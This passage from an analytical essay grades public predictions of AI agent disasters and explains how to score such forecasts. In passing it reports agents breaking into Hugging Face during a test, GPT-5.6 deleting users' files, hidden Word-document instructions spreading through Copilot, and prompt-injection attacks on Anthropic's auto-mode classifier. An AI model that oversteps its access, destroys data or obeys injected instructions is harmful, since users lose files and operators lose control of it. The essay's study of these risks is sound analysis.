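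Willison also predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing", meaning that programmers would be able to easily run code where it could not damage the rest of the computer. Both predictions could come true if the disaster came first, but solving sandboxing would make the disaster less likely.

He then admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it never happens. Suppose he made six such forecasts over three years and all of them failed. If each predicted attack had a 95% chance of happening, the chance of six failures would be one in 64 million. If each had a 20% chance, it would be 26%. The Jeffreys method used earlier for Cyera's records gives a 13% chance of an attack in the year after three years without one, or 39% if exposure is five times as high as before. Such a record is therefore compatible with a real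 and growing risk, but not with an attack being nearly certain each time.

Willison gave no probability himself. The notes to a later podcast in Lenny's Newsletter use the word "likely" and set no deadline.

Several events in 2026 resembled parts of his prediction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*), but they did so during a test, not because an attacker had hijacked a deployed agent. The same month, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, mostly when it had full access and no sandbox. Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, which is how a worm spreads, but this was a research finding, not an actual outbreak.

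On 8 August, after all three, Willison wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year", so he evidently did not think any of them had settled the question. He and the podcast's hosts had revisited some of their January predictions a few days earlier, but he gave no verdict on this one in his note on that episode. No event by early December 2026 clearly fits his description. The prediction should stay open until 31 December and count as a miss if nothing changes. Even if it came true, we would learn little about the ten-million-dollar question proposed earlier, because that question excludes hijacked agents.

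### Otter's listed company

Thomas Otter predicted that "in the next 18 months or so" an agent would bring a significant listed company "to its knees", in an account of his talk at the annual meeting of the investment firm Acadian Ventures. He mentioned bankruptcy protection, a "massive miss", a battered share price and the departure of the chief executive.

The post has no date, but a reader's comment under it indicates that Otter most likely wrote it in 2025. The comment links to a prediction that the reader posted on LinkedIn "early this year". LinkedIn builds the time of posting into each post's number, and hers corresponds to 11 January 2025. Otter's 18 months would then end between July 2026 and June 2027, and "or so" could add a few more months. In December 2026, readers cannot be sure from the post whether the deadline has passed.

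Otter bases his argument on the business software that many companies installed in the late 1990s. As he recalls, failed projects made Hershey miss Halloween, cut Nike's share price by 20% and helped to bankrupt the drug wholesaler FoxMeyer. He thinks agents will change companies at least as much, so their failures will do as much damage. His examples support the claim that a bad installation can ruin a firm, but he doesn't say how many installations went well. They also leave the criteria unclear. Nike survived easily, and readers could disagree about whether a 20% fall means a company is on its knees.

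Otter calls it "pretty much inevitable" that an agent will cause "some serious damage" at some point, and separately predicts the ruin of a listed company within 18 months. The first claim is weaker and has no deadline, and almost anything that happens at a steady rate is inevitable in the long run. If agents ruined a listed company once every five years on average (an assumed rate), the chance of at least one case would be 95% over 15 years but only 26% over 18 months.

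No company clearly meets Otter's description so far. His prediction is at best unresolved, and he does not appear to have graded it.

### Forrester's public breach

The research firm Forrester publishes a list of predictions each autumn. Its *Predictions 2026* forecasts that an agentic AI deployment "will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025), the breach could be accidental or deliberate, and Paddy Harrington, the analyst behind the forecast, expected agents to sacrifice accuracy for speed unless companies restrained them.

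This forecast is easier to grade than Otter's because it has a clear year and two conditions. The breach condition is probably the easier one to meet. Forrester's explanation mentions harm to the integrity or availability of data as well as leaks, so the PocketOS deletion might count. But the public accounts of the agent incidents described earlier do not report that anyone was dismissed over them. A company could also dismiss somebody quietly, so a forecaster could never show that the dismissal condition had failed. Harrington thought such dismissals would be unfair, since a breach usually follows a "cascade of failures", so this half of the forecast is more about how managers will respond than about what agents will do.

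There is no minimum loss. A leak of three customer records followed by one dismissal would count, but a fifty-million-dollar error would not if nobody lost their job over it.

| Prediction | Deadline | Stated probability | Grade in early December 2026 | Author's own grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison: "Challenger disaster" for coding agents | End of 2026 | None | Open, with no clear case | Still open in August 2026; earlier versions failed |
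| Otter: agent ruins a listed company | Between July 2026 and mid-2027, "or so" | None | No clear case; deadline uncertain | None found in the post |
| Forrester: public breach and dismissals | End of 2026 | None | First condition arguable, second unproven | No published grade apparent |

None of these predictions can be given a Brier or log score, because none includes a probability. If the event fails to happen, a reader who took "will" to mean 95% would give Forrester a Brier score of 0.90, while one who took it to mean 70% would give it 0.49. A forecaster can also claim afterwards to have meant the lower probability.

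### How little one outcome shows

Suppose a forecaster says that a publicly reported ten-million-dollar loss is 95% likely next year. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.0025 if such a loss occurs and 0.90 if it doesn't. Under the log score, the penalties are 0.05 and 3.0.

A hit brings only a tiny penalty, but it is weak evidence for the 95% forecast because a more cautious forecaster would have been right too. We assume a rival forecast of 63%, which corresponds to one expected loss and is close to the 0.91 estimated from Cyera's record with fivefold growth in exposure. If we initially think the two forecasters are equally likely to have the right probability, a hit raises our confidence in the 95% from 50% to 60%, while a miss lowers it to 12%.

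Correct predictions also attract more attention than failed ones. If 20 commentators each predict a different disaster, and each disaster independently has a 15% chance of happening, there is a 96% chance that at least one commentator will be right. Journalists will probably interview whoever was right, and few will look up the others.

Exaggeration is even harder to detect. If the right probability is 95%, a person who says 99% gets a Brier score only 0.0016 worse on average, and a log score 0.041 worse. The exaggerator scores better whenever the event happens, which is 19 times in 20, and worse only on the rare miss, when the log score is 4.6 instead of 3.0. Honest forecasts still score better on average under both rules, but someone who makes one forecast a year may retire before making enough of them for the difference to show.

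### How long a record has to be

To compare two forecasters, divide the probability that one gave to what happened by the probability that the other gave. Each time the event happens, the record favours a 99% forecaster over a 90% forecaster by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. These ratios multiply if the forecasts are independent, so the number n of straight hits needed for odds of 20 to 1 satisfies

1.1ⁿ ≥ 20

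which gives n = 32. A single miss counts 10 to 1 against the 99% forecaster, because she gave it a probability of 1% and her rival gave it 10%. She would then need 25 hits to get back ahead and 56 to reach 20 to 1.

| Forecast | Rival forecast | Straight hits needed for 20 to 1 | Odds against the forecast from one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| 95% | 63% | 8 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 95% | 90% | 56 | 2 to 1 |
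| 99% | 90% | 32 | 10 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 73 | 5 to 1 |

With one forecast a year, the tests in the top two rows would take less than a decade, but the others would take longer than most careers. Even if 99% is the correct probability for each forecast, a forecaster has a 28% chance of being wrong at least once in 32 attempts.

We can also test a forecaster without comparing it with a rival, using the same calculation that put an upper limit on the share of large losses among Cyera's cases. It takes 299 correct predictions in a row to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. Even a forecaster with a true miss rate of one in a thousand would fail the longer test about a quarter of the time.

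A forecaster could build a long record faster by answering many questions a year on a range of topics. This would test how well she judges probabilities in general, but not whether she understands agent losses. Thirty questions about agents in the same year would not give 30 independent results, since one defective model could determine the answers to many of them.

The same problem arises with much larger numbers, as in a recent security test. According to Willison, Anthropic hired a firm to test its coding agent in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, and all 720 of the firm's prompt injection attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for such attacks is probably below 0.4%. But they came from 72 scenarios, and if every attempt at a scenario tends to end the same way, the limit is about 4%. Later that month Rehberger published a different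 kind of attack on auto mode, which he says works 80% of the time. The 720 failures were not evidence about the success rate of attacks left out of the test.

### Getting more information from one year

A forecast of a 95% chance of at least one loss within a year also implies how often losses should occur and how soon the first should come. If the rate of losses is steady, the Poisson formula gives three expected losses in the year, a 22% chance of at least one in any given month, a 53% chance of at least one in any given quarter, and a median wait of 2.8 months for the first. These figures can all be compared with the losses that actually occur.

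The number of losses is the most useful evidence. The table compares the 95% forecaster, who expects three losses, with the 63% forecaster, who expects one. The last two columns give the odds between the two forecasters, first using the exact number of losses and then using only whether any loss occurred.

| Losses in the year | Chance with three expected | Chance with one expected | Odds from the count | Odds from yes or no |
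|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 37% | 7.4 to 1 for the 63% | 7.4 to 1 for the 63% |
| 1 | 15% | 37% | 2.5 to 1 for the 63% | 1.5 to 1 for the 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 18% | 1.2 to 1 for the 95% | 1.5 to 1 for the 95% |
| 3 | 22% | 6% | 3.7 to 1 for the 95% | 1.5 to 1 for the 95% |
| 4 | 17% | 1.5% | 11 to 1 for the 95% | 1.5 to 1 for the 95% |

If exactly one loss occurs, the near-certain forecaster can claim to have been right, but the evidence favours the rival, because someone who expects three losses should be mildly surprised to see only one. If three a year is the right rate, counting the losses will on average produce odds of 20 to 1 in favour of that rate in two or three years, while recording only whether any loss occurred each year will take about ten.

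Even if each root cause counts as one loss event, separate faults may cluster in the same month. If they do, the counts will vary more than the Poisson model allows, and the odds in the table will be too strong.

The time until the first loss allows an earlier test than the full-year count. Having no loss by the end of June favours the 63% forecaster over the 95% forecaster by 2.7 to 1. A first loss before about the middle of July favours the 95% forecaster, and a later one favours the 63% forecaster. The test should use the date the loss occurred and allow for late reports. If the rate is steady, the dates add nothing about the average rate once the full-year count is known, so adding the two scores together would count the same evidence twice. The dates can still show whether the rate was steady.

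Testing the forecast at other thresholds helps because large losses are rare. With three expected losses above ten million dollars, the tail rule from the bank records gives the following.

| Tail index (assumed) | Expected losses above $1 million | Chance of at least one above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 | 45% |
| 1 | 30 | 26% |
| 1.3 | 60 | 14% |

A near-certain forecast of a ten-million-dollar loss therefore implies at least a dozen or so losses above one million. If only half of those become public and the index is 0.7, a forecaster should expect to see about 7.5, with only a 2% chance of seeing two or fewer. A forecast could fail this test even if a single ten-million-dollar loss that year made it come true.

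### Comparison with a base-rate forecast

Any of these scores is hard to interpret alone. If losses occurred every month, every forecaster would get an excellent-looking log score, such as 0.05. The natural comparison is with a simple forecast that uses only the past frequency of losses and growth in exposure, recorded at the same time for exactly the same question.

On average, the forecast closer to the true probability gets the better Brier score, so a forecaster who says 95% will beat a base rate of 63% whenever the true probability is above 79%, the midpoint. With the log score, which penalizes confident misses more heavily, the true probability has to be above 83%. Beating the base rate over many years therefore shows that large losses are more likely than the base rate, but not that they are 95% likely.

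The base rate should also change as the record grows. After each year without the predicted disaster, the Jeffreys formula gives a lower estimate unless exposure has risen enough to offset the decrease. A commentator who repeats the same 95% forecast has to explain why those years did not lower it.

### Overlapping windows and moved deadlines

Suppose a commentator says on the first day of every month in 2027 that a disaster will happen "within the next 12 months". If one happens on 15 December 2027, all 12 forecasts come true. Counting that one event as 12 hits would make a lucky guess look like a long record. Five years of these forecasts provide 60 statements but only about five separate years of evidence. The simplest solution is to score one forecast per calendar year. Willison's August remark was likewise a reminder of his January forecast rather than a new forecast.

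Moving the deadline after each miss makes a forecaster more likely to be right eventually. If the true rate is one disaster every five years, a forecast of a disaster within a year has an 18% chance of coming true, but a person who repeats it for five years has a 63% chance of being right at least once. Scoring the forecast every year counts the misses as well as the hits. A forecaster who says 95% each time would have an average Brier score of about 0.74, where lower is better, against 0.15 for one who says 18%.

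A new forecast can also replace an old one before anyone has checked the old one. Forrester's *Cybersecurity Trends* page dates the firm's security predictions for 2027 to 30 September 2026, three months before the 2026 ones expired. Professional Security's *AI, cyber predictions* lists among the new predictions a global outage caused by an AI-generated flaw and an AI-related lawsuit that forces out the leaders of a large organisation. IT-Online's *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend* (2026) describes the outage as spreading "across multiple industries". These events differ from the breach predicted for 2026, so Forrester has not strictly moved its deadline. But readers who follow only the newest list won't learn whether the old predictions came true.

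Predictions of a "first" event are especially easy to repeat. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) reported Forrester's 2026 forecast of a first public breach caused by agentic AI. A year later, Infobae's *Ciberataques entre inteligencias artificiales a velocidad de máquina* (2026) reported that the security company BeyondTrust expected the "first serious incident" with an agent to test how companies respond. BeyondTrust also thought the first publicly acknowledged, fully autonomous breach could come in 2027, with agents finding weaknesses, combining attacks and extracting data. The Hugging Face attack had already come very close to that. A forecaster who uses the word "first" should say which earlier events do not count, and why.

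Some vendors check their past predictions. IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI reviews its main 2026 projections in its new forecast. This is good practice, though TrendAI is judging its own predictions and sells security products. TrendAI also claims in the new forecast that rushed patches raise the odds of a massive outage. That may well be true, but no single year's events could disprove it.

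### Rising rates

A commentator whose predictions have failed may reply that the risk is growing and that this year is different. This can be a good argument. If the expected number of losses doubles every year and is now three a year, it was 1.5 last year, 0.75 the year before and 0.375 the year before that. The chance that all three of those years passed without a loss is then 7%, or 24% if the rate tripled every year. A few years without a loss therefore do not rule out a 95% chance of a loss this year.

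However, the same growth means the earlier forecasts should have been less confident. With yearly doubling, the right probabilities for those three years were 31%, 53% and 78%, so a person who said 95% in all four years can't use growth to excuse the misses. The forecaster should state the growth rate in advance, along with a measure of exposure that others can check.

Growth within the year changes the monthly figures too. If the rate rose evenly from 1.5 to 4.5 losses a year, the average would still be three a year, and the probability of at least one loss in the year would still be 95%. But the chance of a loss in the first quarter would fall from 53% to 37%, and the median wait for the first loss would rise from 2.8 to 4.1 months.

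Better safeguards could also reduce the rate. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. The share getting through would fall from 86% to 11%, a factor of about eight, so agents could receive eight times as many dangerous commands without more of them taking effect. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and Willison wants independent confirmation. Still, a forecaster who assumes that use will grow eightfold but ignores safeguards leaves out a change that could offset that growth.

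### Why a disaster is not "due"

If losses occur at a steady rate, a long quiet period does not make one more likely, though people often feel that it does. If a forecast gives a 95% chance of a loss during a calendar year and none has occurred by the end of June, the chance of one in the remaining six months is 78%, because less time is left. If there is still no loss by the end of November, the chance of one in December is 22%.

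The probability should usually fall further, because months without a loss are evidence that the rate is lower than the forecaster thought. The earlier forecaster, who considers rates of 0.3 and 5.7 losses a year equally likely, starts with a 63% chance of a loss during the year. After six months without one, the higher rate is very unlikely, and the chance of a loss in the second half of the year is only 19%. Raising the forecast at that point because a loss is "due" would be a mistake.

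The argument is defensible if, as Willison argues, people become more careless each time nothing goes wrong, a pattern called normalization of deviance. The rate would then rise during a quiet period because of growing carelessness, not the passage of time. A forecaster could measure that carelessness by tracking the share of coding agents that run with full access and no sandbox. If that share rises while use also grows, a higher forecast is reasonable. If it falls, normalization of deviance gives no reason to raise the forecast.

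### A scoring sheet

The sheet below scores a near-certain forecast against a base-rate forecast for 2027. Both forecasters answer the model question given with the prediction markets, and complete their columns before the year starts. All counts refer to losses that become public before the question closes. Both forecasters use a tail index of 1. The forecasts, the forecasters' past records and the outcome are all hypothetical.

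| Entry | Near-certain forecast | Base-rate forecast | Outcome | Log scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Model question for 2027, closing 30 June 2028 | Same | | |
| Date of forecast | 1 December 2026 | Same | | |
| Earlier forecasts of this event | Two, both misses | None | | |
| Change in the rate during the year | None | None | | |
| At least one loss of $10 million | 95% | 63% | Yes | 0.05 and 0.46 |
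| Number of losses of $10 million or more | 3 expected | 1 expected | 1 | 1.90 and 1.00 |
| Quarter of the first loss | 53% in the first quarter | 22% in the first quarter | Fourth quarter | 2.89 and 2.26 |
| Number of losses of $1 million or more | 30 expected | 10 expected | 12 | 9.1 and 2.4 |
| At least one loss of $100 million | 26% | 10% | No | 0.30 and 0.10 |

The near-certain forecaster scores better on the headline question but worse on all the others. The log scores should not be added together, because the same loss affects several rows. The best main score is the one for the number of ten-million-dollar losses, and the other rows help explain it.

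The row for one million dollars tests the tail index as well as the rate. If both forecasters had chosen an index of 0.7 instead of 1, the near-certain forecaster would have expected 15 losses above that amount and the other would have expected 5. Twelve losses would then favour the near-certain forecaster, with a log score of 2.5 against 5.7 (lower is better). Each forecaster therefore has to choose an index before the year starts, because almost any forecast can be made to fit the results if the index is chosen afterwards.

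A forecaster who changes her mind during the year should add a dated column and leave the original in place. The new column should cover only the remaining months, because a loss in March can't count in favor of a forecast made in October.
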